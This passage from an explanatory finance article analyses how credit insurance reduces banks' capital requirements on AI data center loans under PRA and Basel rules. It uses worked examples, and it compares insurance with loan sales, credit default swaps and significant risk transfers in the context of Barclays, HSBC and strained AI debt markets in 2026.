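| Other operating project | 100% | $65 million | $31.2 million | $19.5 million |
| Project not yet operating | 130% | $84.5 million | $42.9 million | $31.2 million |

Insurance therefore frees the most capital on loans the regulator considers riskiest. It would free none on a loan to a hyperscaler rated AA, since the borrower's risk weight would already be 20%.

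A data center's risk weight falls from 130% to 100% once the PRA counts the project as operating. To qualify, its income must cover any remaining construction obligations and its long-term debt must be declining. Even a finished, fully leased campus would seem not to qualify if its owner pays only interest until a balloon payment at the end, because its debt isn't shrinking.

A project can get the 80% weight more easily with a creditworthy tenant. If the project depends on one main customer, that customer must itself have a weight of 80% or less, which for a company means, in practice, a rating of BBB- or better. The customer must also protect lenders from losses if the project ends early, and lenders must be able to take control after a default. The project's income must come from a contract whose payments don't vary with demand, or from a regulated rate of return. A long lease to a hyperscaler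 could meet these conditions, but a lease to a neocloud rated BB could not, because the neocloud's own weight would be too high.

The project finance weights apply only to loans that don't count as real estate lending, and many data center loans are secured by a building. If a bank has to classify one as a property development loan, the international standard generally sets a weight of 150%. The 60% cover would then free as much as $50.7 million. Two banks could make similar loans and report different capital savings, depending on how much each bank relied on the project's income rather than the property.

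A bank needs less capital for money the borrower hasn't drawn yet. Undrawn commitments generally count at 40% of their value, so a $500 million construction loan with $100 million drawn counts as $260 million before the bank applies a risk weight. Some of the debt Barclays wants to insure may be undrawn, which would reduce the initial capital saving. The saving would grow as the borrower drew the money, if the policy covered those later drawings.

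### What the policy has to promise

Regulators call this kind of insurance *unfunded credit protection*. The insurer doesn't set aside cash for the bank, so the bank has only what the PRA (2026) calls "the promise from a third party to pay" after a default. The bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets only if that promise meets strict conditions.

Under the international Basel standard, the protection must meet five main tests:

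- It must be direct, giving the bank its own claim on the insurer.
- It must be explicit about which loan and how much of it the insurer covers.
- It must be irrevocable. The insurer can't cancel the cover or raise its price because the borrower has weakened, although it may cancel if the bank stops paying premiums.
- It must be unconditional, with no term outside the bank's control that could release the insurer from paying.
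- It must pay promptly after a default, without making the bank sue the borrower first.

Many terms of the model policy fit these tests closely. For instance, the bank can claim before it sells the building, and the premium usually stays fixed. The insurers can choose to pay the whole claim early or on the original schedule, which also fits because the Basel standard lets a guarantor either pay everything at once or take over the borrower's future payments.

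No insurance policy is literally unconditional, since the insurer can refuse a claim if the bank commits fraud or changes the loan without permission. The bank controls those events, so they needn't disqualify the policy for capital relief. An exclusion for nuclear contamination is harder to defend, because a bank can't prevent a nuclear accident. An insurer worried about AI might want to exclude losses caused by a tenant's bankruptcy or falling demand for computing. A bank that accepted such a clause would probably lose its capital relief and much of its protection.

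"Timely" is also open to interpretation. The Basel standard gives no number of days, and insurers usually have up to 180 days to decide a claim, whereas a bank guarantee pays on demand. The bank has to satisfy itself, and potentially its supervisor, that the policy wording is good enough. The PRA requires a bank to check that its protection is legally enforceable in every relevant jurisdiction, and to produce an independent written legal opinion on request. A Texas campus with a British lender and an insurer in Bermuda could involve the laws of at least three jurisdictions. The bank must also keep assessing the borrower's credit as fully as it would without the insurance.

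A policy that ends before the loan does earns only part of the relief. The Basel formula for this is:

recognized cover = actual cover × (years of cover − 0.25) ÷ (years of loan − 0.25)

If the $300 million of cover lasted three years and the loan lasted five, the bank could count only about $174 million of it. With a 20% risk weight for the insurers and 100% for the borrower, the capital freed would drop from $31.2 million to about $18 million. This matters for data centers because their loans can run for many years, while an insurer unsure about AI may prefer a short policy.

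### Whether the premium is worth paying

In the example, the premium is $3 million a year, half the margin on the insured part. The bank can use the $31.2 million of freed capital for other business, which would earn about $3.7 million a year at a 12% return.

The apparent profit of $700,000 leaves out the cost of replacing the freed capital, which was helping to fund the old loan. The bank now has to borrow $31.2 million to replace it, which costs about $1.2 million a year at an interest rate of 4%. That reduces the value of the freed capital to about $2.5 million a year, which is less than the premium.

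The insurance pays only when the losses it covers, an average of $2.1 million a year, are included. The bank's gain is:

$2.5 million + $2.1 million − $3 million = $1.6 million a year

With insurance, the original loan makes less money but earns a higher return on capital, because it uses about half as much capital. Without insurance, the bank earns a $10 million margin and expects to lose $3.5 million, leaving $6.5 million on $65 million of capital, or 10%. With insurance, it earns $7 million after the premium and expects to lose $1.4 million, leaving $5.6 million on $33.8 million, or almost 17%. Both returns leave out tax, running costs and the interest that the capital saves.

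The gain depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only the assumptions listed in it, and the premium is $3 million unless otherwise noted.

| What changes | Capital freed | Bank's gain or loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $31.2 million | +$1.6 million |
| The project isn't operating yet (130% weight) | $42.9 million | +$2.5 million |
| The insurers are rated A instead of AA | $19.5 million | +$0.7 million |
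| The chance of default is 0.5% instead of 2% | $31.2 million | About zero |
| The insurers are rated A and the chance of default is 0.5% | $19.5 million | −$0.9 million |
| Insurers charge 80% of the margin on their part ($4.8 million) | $31.2 million | −$0.2 million |
| The bank has no profitable use for the capital | $31.2 million, unused | −$0.9 million |
| The policy fails the regulator's conditions | Nothing | −$0.9 million |

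Insurers would normally charge less for a loan with a 0.5% chance of default, so the losses in those rows could be smaller or disappear. The rows still show why a bank might overpay for cover on a safe loan if it set the premium as a simple share of the margin. In the original example, the bank breaks even when the premium is about 77% of the margin on the insured part.

The comparison also slightly understates the benefit, because banks usually state their return targets after tax, but the premium is a pre-tax expense. The benefit is larger for a bank that can earn more on its capital. HSBC aims for a return on tangible equity (roughly, shareholders' money excluding items such as goodwill) of 17% or more. If it could earn 17% on the freed capital, the gain in the original example would roughly double to $3.2 million a year, but if it earned only 7%, there would be almost no gain.

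The risks that hurt the bank most in the table are that its supervisor rejects the cover and that it has too few good new loans to make. Neither is part of the insurance contract's price. Barclays reportedly wanted room to lend more to AI projects, so it would have an immediate use for the freed capital. But the new loans would soon expose it to the same industry again, unless it insured them too.

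### What changes when a bank uses its own models

The weights above come from the standardized approach, which any bank can use. With permission from the PRA, a large bank can instead use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. It puts those estimates into a formula set by regulators, which can be simplified to:

risk weight = 12.5 × loss given default × (default rate in a very bad year − average default rate) × maturity adjustment

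A "very bad year" is one so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The 12.5 is 1 divided by the 8% minimum capital ratio.

The formula gives a bad-year default rate of about 19% for the borrower in the example, whose average default rate is 2%. If the loan has an average maturity of 2.5 years and a 35% loss given default, its risk weight is about 89%. A large, very strong insurer might have an average default rate of 0.05%, the lowest the standard allows, and a bad-year rate of about 2.8%. With the standard's 45% loss given default for financial companies, the insurer's risk weight is about 27%. Insuring 60% of the loan would free about $24 million of capital, less than the $31.2 million in the simpler calculation.

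Project loans are hard to model because banks have few defaults to learn from and each project is different. Many banks therefore sort them into supervisory categories, a method known as *slotting*. The bank judges the project's finances, contracts, owners and security, then labels the loan strong, good, satisfactory or weak. The usual Basel risk weights are 70%, 90%, 115% and 250%, respectively.

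Under slotting, insurance can also limit the extra capital a bank needs when a loan is downgraded, even before the borrower misses a payment. If an uninsured $500 million loan fell from good to weak, perhaps because construction was running very late, the bank would need another $104 million of capital at a 13% ratio. If insurers covered 60% of the loan, only the bank's remaining $200 million would move to the higher risk weight, and it would need another $41.6 million.

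A bank with its own models may still end up using the standardized weight for the insurer on the insured part, which the PRA calls the Risk-Weight Substitution Method. Another method, Parameter Substitution, puts the insurer's figures into the formula. The PRA requires a bank to use the same method for the same type of protection, so it can't choose whichever gives the lower number for each policy.

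The new rules also limit how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using models. Its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below a set share, eventually 72.5%, of what the standardized approach would give. This *output floor* applies to the bank's total rather than to each loan, but for a bank at the floor, a project loan with a 130% standardized weight effectively counts at about 94%, even if slotting gives it 70%. Insurance would therefore be worth more to that bank than the 70% weight implies.

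### The dispute over an insurer's failure

The formula multiplies everything by the 45% loss given default. This figure implies that a bank with a valid claim on a bankrupt insurer would lose 45 cents on the dollar. Banks and insurers argue that this is far too high.

At a hearing of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts and coordinates bank rules in the EU, industry groups supported substitution in principle. Slides in *Credit Insurance Mandate* (2024), from the trade finance association ITFA, said banks welcomed "a level playing field" and clearer rules. The dispute was over how large a loss to assume on direct exposures to insurers. ITFA (2025) put it at no more than 22%, even in its most cautious analysis.

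Using 22% in the formula would cut the strong insurer's weight from about 27% to 13%. On the $500 million loan, that would free roughly another $5 million of capital. A bank that used the standardized weight would free no extra capital, because that weight depends on the insurer's rating, not a separate estimate of loss.

The loss would probably be below 45%, because policyholders in the UK and the EU generally get paid before an insolvent insurer's other unsecured creditors, and the bank still has its claim on the borrower. In the example, a loss of 35% of the insured amount remained after the building was sold. If the insurers paid only 55% of that, the bank would lose about 16% of the insured amount (45% of 35%).

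On September 12, 2024, the PRA declined to depart from the Basel treatment because so few credit insurers had failed that it lacked enough evidence, according to ICISA's *EBA publishes report long awaited report on the use of credit insurance*. Three weeks later, in a report that the European Commission had requested, the EBA (2024) similarly called for EU rules to stay aligned with Basel. It had taken the same position in 2020, when it found no case for preferential treatment.

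ITFA responded with a more detailed study of defaults, claims and recoveries recorded in Global Credit Data, a database that banks contribute to. It adjusted the results for a downturn and for uncertainty in the data. Based on the study, ITFA reported in June 2025 that the required loss figure was at least twice what lenders had experienced, both on loans to insurers and on loans that insurers covered.

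This evidence is useful, although ITFA's members have a financial interest in the outcome. It doesn't fully answer the supervisors' objection. Insurers rarely fail, which is good evidence that a strong insurer is unlikely to fail, but much weaker evidence of how much a bank would recover if one did. Past claims on ordinary loans may also be a poor guide to a year when many data centers default and their buildings lose value at the same time. A figure below 45% seems justified for most insured loans, but it's harder to be confident that 22% is high enough for data center loans.

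The supervisors' position stands in the UK for now. The PRA's final rules make insurance less attractive to some banks that use their own models, but they still let banks use it to reduce the capital they must hold.

### How much capital Barclays and HSBC have

HSBC's CET1 ratio was 13.9% at the end of September 2026, down 0.2 percentage points from June and slightly below its target of 14% to 14.5%, according to 信報財經新聞's *滙控丨第三季稅前盈利升32% 回購規模維持10億美元* (2026). Earlier in the year, the ratio fell to its lowest since 2022 after HSBC bought out the other shareholders of its Hong Kong subsidiary Hang Seng Bank, according to Mok's *HSBC CET1 hits 2022 low after Hang Seng buyout* (2026).

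HSBC expects Basel 3.1 to increase its ratio by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points on January 1, 2027. That would raise the September figure to 14.3% or 14.4%, back within the target range without any new insurance.

Barclays expects its group ratio to be between 13% and 14% for 2026, and analysts expected 14.2%, according to *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估* (杨, 2026). Barclays' *Q3 2026 Pillar 3 Report* (2026) gives a ratio of 12.4% at the end of September for Barclays Bank PLC, the subsidiary that includes the investment bank. The subsidiary's ratio isn't directly comparable with HSBC's, which covers the whole group. Barclays also expects a return on tangible equity above 12% in 2026, close to the return in the example.

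Insurance could still free a useful amount of capital for Barclays. If insurers rated AA- or better covered half of a fully drawn $10 billion portfolio with a 100% risk weight, risk-weighted assets would fall by $4 billion. At a 13% capital ratio, that would free $520 million, enough to support another $4 billion of similar uninsured loans. With insurers rated in the A range, it would free $325 million, enough to support another $2.5 billion.

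The effect at HSBC would likely be much smaller. Insuring 60% of a $1 billion portfolio on the better of those terms would free about $62 million, which would hardly change the bank's capital ratio.

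## Why insure the loans rather than sell them or use other hedges?

A bank with too much data center debt can sell some of the loans to another lender. It can also keep the loans and pay someone else to bear part of the losses, through credit default swaps, a significant risk transfer (SRT) or insurance.

| | Loan sale | Credit default swap (CDS) | SRT | Credit insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the risk | The buyer of the loan | A bank or fund that trades swaps | Mostly credit funds and asset managers | Insurers |
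| Money in advance | The buyer pays for the loan | Some collateral, which changes with the swap's price | Usually cash or securities for the full amount at risk | Normally none |
| Losses covered | All losses on the part sold | The fall in value of a named company's debt after it defaults | The first or junior losses on a portfolio, up to a limit | An agreed percentage of the loss on each loan |
| Cost to the bank | A discount, all at once | A yearly premium set by the market | A coupon on the investors' money | A yearly premium, often a share of the loan's margin |
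| Does the borrower find out? | Usually, and it may have to agree | No | Usually not | Usually not, unless the bank needs permission to share documents |
| Relief for the bank | Capital, cash and room under its limits | Capital, if the swap matches the borrower | Capital on the whole portfolio, and some room under its limits | Capital and room under its limits, on the insured part |

HSBC sold its position in one data center financing, planned an SRT on other loans and asked insurers about cover.

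### What a sale costs

Selling a loan removes the most risk because the buyer bears every loss on the part it buys. The bank also gets cash it can lend again. The borrower usually finds out because it has a new lender, and many loan agreements give it a say in who that lender can be.

The drawback of selling in 2026 was the low price. HSBC sold its $300 million position in the financing of an Oracle data center at about 85 cents on the dollar, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers*. The data center is part of Stargate, a US building program led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. In September, banks were quoting 89 to 91 cents for the $18 billion loan for the New Mexico campus, another Stargate site, and sales had stalled, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, which cites the Financial Times.

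A discount also reduces the capital that a sale is meant to free. HSBC's discount was $45 million, and if the bank still valued the loan at its full amount, that loss reduced its capital by the same amount. With a 100% risk weight and a 13% capital ratio, the sale would have freed only $39 million, leaving the bank with $6 million less spare capital, before tax. On those assumptions, a sale frees capital for new loans only if the price is above 87 cents on the dollar.

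Insurance can be much cheaper if the bank buys it early. Suppose insurers had covered 60% of the same $300 million. If the borrower had defaulted and lenders had lost 35% of their money, the loss would have cost the bank $42 million, slightly less than HSBC gave up by selling. At the 1% rate in the earlier example, the premium would have been $1.8 million a year.

But no insurer would charge so little once a loan trades at 85 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price earns roughly 4 extra percentage points a year if the loan has five years left and the borrower repays in full. Insurers can see the same prices, so they would want a similar reward for the risk.

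In November, ING of the Netherlands and Société Générale of France were nonetheless trying to sell up to $800 million of data center debt, including loans for several Oracle-related construction projects, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). The newspaper linked the sales to growing wariness about AI risk and to fears of tighter regulation after the US midterm elections. A bank that seriously doubts a borrower will repay has good reason to sell at a discount, since insurance would still leave it with part of the loss. But it may not find many buyers, as PFI described sellers of project loans as facing "a tough crowd".

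### Why swaps rarely fit a data center

A credit default swap pays its buyer if a named company defaults. The payment depends on what the company's debt is worth afterward. If its bonds trade at 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays 60 cents for each dollar of protection. The buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt, and the company never learns who has bought protection.

This works well for a listed company such as Oracle, which publishes accounts and has bonds that trade every day, so investors are willing to take either side of the swap. A company that owns one data center campus usually keeps its accounts private, and a few banks may hold all its debt, so dealers have little reason to quote a price for a swap on that debt.

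A bank could buy swaps on Oracle to hedge a loan to Oracle's landlord. They would pay if Oracle defaulted, which may be the bank's main worry. But they would pay nothing if the landlord ran out of money because of construction delays while Oracle stayed solvent. They also wouldn't normally reduce the capital the bank needs for the loan, because capital rules generally recognize a swap only if it covers the borrower. An insurance policy on the loan would cover the landlord's default in either case and could reduce the capital the bank needs.

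Swaps can be awkward even when the borrower is a large company, because their prices move daily and those moves affect the bank's profits. *Non-payment insurance grows as banks shun stuttering CDS market*, an older article from the trade publication Risk.net, reported that loan portfolio managers were exploring insurance because swaps had become harder to trade.

### How an SRT splits the losses

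SRT can stand for "significant risk transfer" or "synthetic risk transfer". *Synthetic Risk Transfer (SRT) Transactions in 2026* (Döhl, Parker and colleagues, 2026) lists both, along with several other names for much the same deal. "Synthetic" means that the bank transfers the risk by contract but keeps the loans on its books.

Suppose a bank has a $1 billion portfolio of 20 loans, each for $50 million. Investors deposit $100 million in cash to cover the first $100 million of losses, or 10% of the portfolio. In return, the bank pays them a coupon of the interest the cash earns plus, say, another 8% ($8 million) a year.

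If one borrower defaults and lenders lose 35% of the loan, the bank takes $17.5 million from the investors' deposit. It then pays the coupon on the remaining $82.5 million. When the deal ends, the investors get back whatever is left. The bank loses money only if the portfolio's losses exceed $100 million.

Insurance on 60% of every loan divides the same losses quite differently:

| Loans that default | Total loss | Bank's loss with the SRT | Bank's loss with insurance |
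|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17.5 million | Nothing | $7 million |
| 5 | $87.5 million | Nothing | $35 million |
| 8 | $140 million | $40 million | $56 million |
| 12 | $210 million | $110 million | $84 million |

The SRT protects the bank better if only a few borrowers default, but insurance protects it better once losses pass about $167 million. A bank worried that demand for AI will collapse and most of the borrowers will fail together would therefore prefer insurance, as long as the insurers can pay.

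Most SRT investors put up cash or high-quality securities at the start, so the bank isn't exposed to the risk that they fail to pay, according to *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026) in the BIS Quarterly Review. Insurance normally depends only on the insurer's promise to pay. Insurers that cover slices of SRTs usually don't put up money either, but they account for less than 10% of SRT investment.

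An SRT can free a lot of capital relative to the amount investors risk. The bank still holds the other $900 million of risk, but capital rules treat that risk as safer because the investors absorb the first $100 million of losses. In an example from the BIS article, a deal cuts a portfolio's risk-weighted assets by almost 60%, from €650 million to €263 million. In the earlier insurance example, 60% cover from insurers rated AA- or better cut risk-weighted assets by 48%.

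An SRT typically ends after three to five years, and the bank then has to replace the protection if it wants to keep lending. That could be difficult because relatively few investors buy these deals. In the UK, the ten largest provided nearly 60% of the protection in recent years, according to *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers*. Some investors also borrow to increase their returns, and *Recycling Risk*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper by Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues, warns that SRTs can add to debt in the financial system.

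Still, the market has grown quickly. Banks sold €21 billion of SRT slices in 2024, covering €260 billion of loans. In 2016, they sold less than €5 billion. Crescent Capital Group, which invests in SRTs, expects about $45 billion in 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *滙控擬藉兩宗SRT對沖546億企業貸款風險*. If Crescent is also counting slices, and they make up about the same share of the loans they cover as in 2024, that would cover more than $550 billion of loans.

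Barclays is already one of the biggest users of significant risk transfers (SRTs). It and Société Générale led a record run of corporate deals (Buttle, *Barclays, SocGen lead European banks to new corporate SRT highs*, 2026). In April, Société Générale was considering an SRT on more than €9 billion of loans, with an 8% slice for investors (Bloomberg Law, *Societe Generale Eyes SRT Deal Tied to Over $10 Billion of Loans*, 2026). Barclays therefore presumably knew this option well when it approached insurers about its data center debt.

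### Why a few large loans are hard to put in an SRT

SRT investors like portfolios with many borrowers, where one default does little damage. Nadeau's *TD Bank Taps Historical Investors for $5B Large Corporate SRT* describes a portfolio of roughly 140 to 150 borrowers, with loans averaging about $34 million. The investors were to cover the first 10% of losses.

Data center loans are far larger. If the roughly 20 banks that made the $18 billion New Mexico loan had split it equally, each would have lent $900 million, so one bank's share of the loan for a single campus could make up nearly all of a $1 billion portfolio.

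Suppose the $1 billion portfolio in the example contained four loans of $250 million instead of 20 of $50 million. The expected loss would be the same, but a single default would cost $87.5 million and use up most of the investors' deposit. If each borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year, and the defaults are unrelated, the investors have a 33% chance of losing at least that much over five years. With 20 loans, the chance is about 4%.

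Data center defaults would probably be correlated, so even the portfolio of 20 is riskier than that 4% suggests. Adding other kinds of loans helps only up to a point. If data center loans made up 30% of the portfolio and all of them defaulted, a 35% loss on them would come to $105 million, and the investors would lose their whole deposit even if every other borrower repaid.

Investors in a portfolio of 150 companies can rely largely on default statistics. With four data center loans, they would want to read each lease and check whether each site has power, which takes longer. An insurer has to do the same work, but it can insure 10% of one loan and turn down the other three, while an SRT investor takes the first losses on all four.

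### The data center SRTs so far

Some investors have accepted these risks. In early 2026, Octus' *SRT Weekly Wrap* described data center SRTs as a regular rather than occasional source of new deals, because banks were reaching their internal limits. In September, data center SRTs were still a small part of the SRT market, according to 信報財經新聞.

| Bank | Loans | Investors' part | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
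| TD Bank | $2 billion, including data centers and other assets | First 8% of losses | Sold to Blackstone |
| BBVA | €2 billion of project finance, including some data centers | A first-loss slice backed by cash and a second slice without it | Completed |
| HSBC | More than $1 billion for data centers and other AI infrastructure | Not public | Preliminary talks in September |
| HSBC | About $7 billion to large companies, in two deals | Not public | Planned in November |
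| BBVA | About $547 million for data centers | Not public | Talks in November |
| JPMorgan and Citigroup | AI loans, amount not public | Not public | Seeking investors in November |

Nadeau's *Investors Warn Data Center SRTs Function as Asset Gathering* gives the details of the two completed deals. Blackstone's slice of the TD Bank deal would be $160 million if the portfolio is at its full size. BBVA's deal freed close to 80% of the capital the bank had needed for the portfolio. It is weak evidence that investors want data center risk, because technology, media and telecommunications made up about 30% of the loans, and that category includes fiber networks and phone towers. BBVA's November talks, which EconoTimes reported, appear to be about a separate deal.

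HSBC's plans show the same contrast between concentrated and ordinary portfolios. The September talks were about AI infrastructure alone. The two deals it was planning in November covered about $3 billion of US loans and $4 billion of Asia-Pacific loans, and 信報財經新聞 described the borrowers only as large companies. Investors usually cover the first 5% to 15% of a portfolio, which would be $350 million to $1.05 billion across the two deals. HSBC declined to comment. Duarte and Baigorri wrote that Deutsche Bank was also making a similar move to hedge this kind of lending.

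Investors have charged less for data center SRTs than for many deals that look safer. According to Nadeau, data center SRTs priced at 7% to 9%, compared with 8% to 12% for infrastructure SRTs in general, even though projects in development or under construction often made up 50% to 70% of the data center portfolios. His sources attributed the lower pricing to large asset managers that earn fees for investing money and often already own stakes in the data centers. For a manager with such a stake, investing in the SRT would add to a risk it already had.

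The example above supports these sources, although they are unnamed and investors who lost a deal to a lower bidder might well complain that the price was too low. With a 2% annual chance of default and a 35% loss on each default, the $1 billion portfolio loses an average of $7 million a year. An investor who charges 8% on $100 million collects $8 million, which leaves only $1 million for taking the risk, so the price makes sense only if defaults are much rarer than 2%.

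Low SRT prices benefit banks, but 信報財經新聞 reported that by November investors were starting to ask for better terms. JPMorgan and Citigroup were looking for investors at the same time, and a shortage of investors would raise prices for all banks.

### When insurance is the better tool

Insurance works best for a bank that has a few large, healthy loans to unlisted companies and wants to keep lending to them. Barclays is reportedly in a similar position. It wanted to pass on more than half of the risk on some loans, whereas SRT investors usually cover only the first 5% to 15% of losses.

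Selling would have been expensive. If Barclays sold half of its $10 billion at 90 cents on the dollar, it would immediately lose $500 million and free $650 million of capital, a net gain of $150 million in capital. On the same assumptions, insuring half with firms rated AA- or better would free the $520 million estimated earlier and cost perhaps $50 million a year. But Barclays' loans might sell for more than 90 cents, since the known discounts are on Oracle-linked debt.

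An SRT is better than insurance for hundreds of smaller loans, because the bank can cover them all in one deal instead of negotiating a policy for each. It is also better if the bank doubts that insurers could pay after many defaults at once. A sale is better if the bank needs cash or expects the loan to fail, since insurers are unlikely to cover a borrower already in trouble at a price worth paying.

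HSBC's case is less clear. If its data center portfolio of just over $1 billion contains only a few loans, it may be a poor fit for an SRT, which could be one reason the bank also went to insurers. HSBC could use both tools by insuring the largest loans and putting smaller ones into an SRT with loans from other industries, so that no single data center could ruin the investors' portfolio.

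## Why did banks look for cover in October 2026?

By October 2026, AI companies wanted to borrow faster than banks could pass the loans on to other investors. A bank might then buy insurance to make room for more lending, or because it had begun to doubt the loans it already held. Either motive was plausible, because demand for loans and the price of credit risk had both risen sharply.

### How much money the build-out needs

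Analysts expected a handful of hyperscalers to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027 (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*). These capital spending figures leave out most neoclouds and developers.

Bloomberg's story on Barclays, reprinted in Claims Journal, cited a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that global spending on data centers would reach $6.7 trillion by 2030. McKinsey published that forecast in April 2025, in *The cost of compute*. About $1.5 trillion of it was for ordinary computing, leaving $5.2 trillion for AI. In October 2026 the research firm Gartner projected that AI providers alone would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). If the two firms count AI spending in roughly the same way, the forecast rose by about a third in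 18 months.

Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion of AI revenue over the same period. The rest has to come from the companies' other businesses, shareholders or lenders. Mills says debt funds a third of current AI capital spending, although the Goldman Sachs forecast linked in the article is for 2027. A third of $1 trillion would be more than $330 billion of new debt in one year for the hyperscalers alone.

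Borrowing had already grown very quickly. Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* reports that large technology companies sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025, more than four times their average for the previous four years, and $170 billion in the first half of 2026. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董, 2026) reports that by early fall, hyperscalers had sold almost $160 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, and other borrowers about $55 billion of AI-related junk bonds. The $160 billion figure is lower than the earlier $170 billion, probably because the two counts cover different companies. The Wall Street Journal, using a broader definition, found that 49% of all new investment-grade bonds in 2026 had some link to AI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026).

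AI-related debt issued by companies worldwide then fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures that Mills cites. The interest companies had to pay was rising, which suggests that lenders were pulling back, rather than that companies needed less money.

### How growth alone fills a bank's limit

A bank can reach its limit on data center loans even if no borrower defaults. It has to hold each loan until it finds a buyer, so the amount on its books depends on how much it lends each month and how long the loans take to sell.

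Suppose a bank limits its data center lending to $15 billion. It has $8 billion of loans it plans to keep, and each month it commits another $1 billion it plans to sell to other lenders.

| | Commitments for sale each month | Months to sell a loan | Waiting for buyers | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | 2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Lending grows by half | $1.5 billion | 2 | $3 billion | $11 billion |
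| Sales slow down | $1 billion | 5 | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Both happen | $1.5 billion | 5 | $7.5 billion | $15.5 billion |

The bank would stay under its limit with either faster lending or slower sales, but not with both. If it then insured half of the $8 billion it wanted to keep and counted only the uninsured part toward the limit, its exposure would fall to $11.5 billion and it could go on lending.

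The five months in the table come from an executive who runs technology and telecom lending at a big European bank, whom Bloomberg interviewed in late October. The executive said the bank was close to the most it could lend to the industry, and that selling debt or transferring the risk could take five months. The Chinese financial site 金融界 carried a translation of the story, *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). The bank is unnamed, and nothing connects it to Barclays or HSBC in particular. Other banks were pulling back too. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit, according to Mills, and 董 cites reports that Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG had become more careful about data center project loans.

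Banks also risked holding construction loans for longer, because the bonds that usually repay them were getting more expensive to issue. Yields on top-rated data center bonds rose from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to almost 7% by October, according to Morgan Stanley strategist Carolyn Campbell, quoted by 金融界. She said these bonds would be much harder to sell if borrowing costs got close to 8%. Sales of data center ABS and CMBS had reached only about $22 billion for the year, just matching the same period of 2025, even though far more buildings were under construction.

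### What lenders charged for AI risk

In the week of October 19, the cost of protection against a default by Meta hit a record after the company's plans to spend more revived fears that it would sell more debt. The cost of protection on Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX also hit records that week, 金融界 reported.

Most of the increase in what strong technology companies paid to borrow seems to have come from higher interest rates in general, so the record for Meta doesn't mean that investors expected it to fail. Yields on investment-grade technology bonds averaged about 6% in late October, some 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. But the extra yield that investors wanted for holding hyperscaler bonds had risen by only about 0.25 points during 2026, according to 董. For investment-grade companies as a whole, it had risen by 0.04 points. These figures cover different periods and groups of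 companies, so the comparison is rough. It suggests only that investors had started to treat hyperscalers as a separate, slightly riskier group.

Investors demanded much higher yields from weaker borrowers. The price of CoreWeave's five-year bond had fallen 16% since July, and its yield had risen from 10% to 15%, according to a passage quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). At least 18 data center financings in the junk bond and leveraged loan markets had double-digit yields. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer a bigger discount and more interest to find lenders for a $5 billion loan to Volta Infrastructure, another neocloud, and this pushed the loan's yield above 11%.

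Data center developers could no longer count on selling their bonds easily, even with a first-rate tenant. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with a 7.875% interest rate and a promise to repay some of the principal early. All four high-yield data center bonds since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before that.

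Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Citadel, said on October 26 that the credit market was "getting jammed right now because it hasn't figured out a good way" to offload the risk. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the separate trading firm Citadel Securities, gave a reason. A neocloud can often get a strong company to back its debt, but the same few companies back many of these deals, and investors who already own their bonds may not want more. Both firms trade in these markets and could profit from the prices they comment on. Still, Roberts' point fits the CleanSpark sale, which came at a discount despite Meta's backing.

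### What a 60% chance of default means

The passage that Econbrowser quotes also puts CoreWeave's chance of defaulting within five years at more than 60%. That estimate comes from the price of credit default swaps rather than from an analysis of CoreWeave's business.

If the seller of a swap only wants to break even on average, then:

yearly premium = yearly chance of default × loss given default

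Traders commonly assume that lenders lose 60% on an unsecured bond. If the premium is $10 a year on $100 of debt, the yearly chance of default is 10% ÷ 60%, or 16.7%. The company then has an 83.3% chance of surviving any one year, and its chance of surviving five is:

0.833⁵ ≈ 40%

The other 60% is the implied chance of default, which depends heavily on the assumed loss. With the same $10 premium, the implied chance of default over five years would be 76% if the loss given default were 40%, and 49% if it were 80%.

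The calculation also tends to overstate the chance of default, because sellers of protection charge more than they need to break even. They want extra compensation because CoreWeave is most likely to default when other AI companies are also in trouble and sellers would be losing money elsewhere. If that compensation made up a third of the $10 premium, the implied chance of default would fall from 60% to about 45%.

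The price of hedges can also rise when many lenders want protection and few firms want to sell it, even if nobody has learned anything new about the company. In mid-October, more investors were buying swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle, according to *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026).

Even 45% would be alarming for a company that rents so many data centers. But that figure can't be applied to the loans Barclays wanted to insure, because those borrowers aren't public and a loan secured on a building leased to Microsoft has little in common with CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

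### Loans that banks could not sell

Banks had struggled for months to sell some of their largest data center loans. After more than six months, they had still not spread the $38 billion package for the Oracle-leased sites in Texas and Wisconsin, according to SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026). SnipVote publishes AI-written summaries, so it is a weak source for the exact delay, but earlier reports also described banks struggling to sell that debt. The $18 billion New Mexico loan had also fallen to prices typical of troubled debt. In September, after the power supply ran late, Oracle had sent the site's developer a *force majeure* notice, claiming that events outside its control excused it from some of its obligations.

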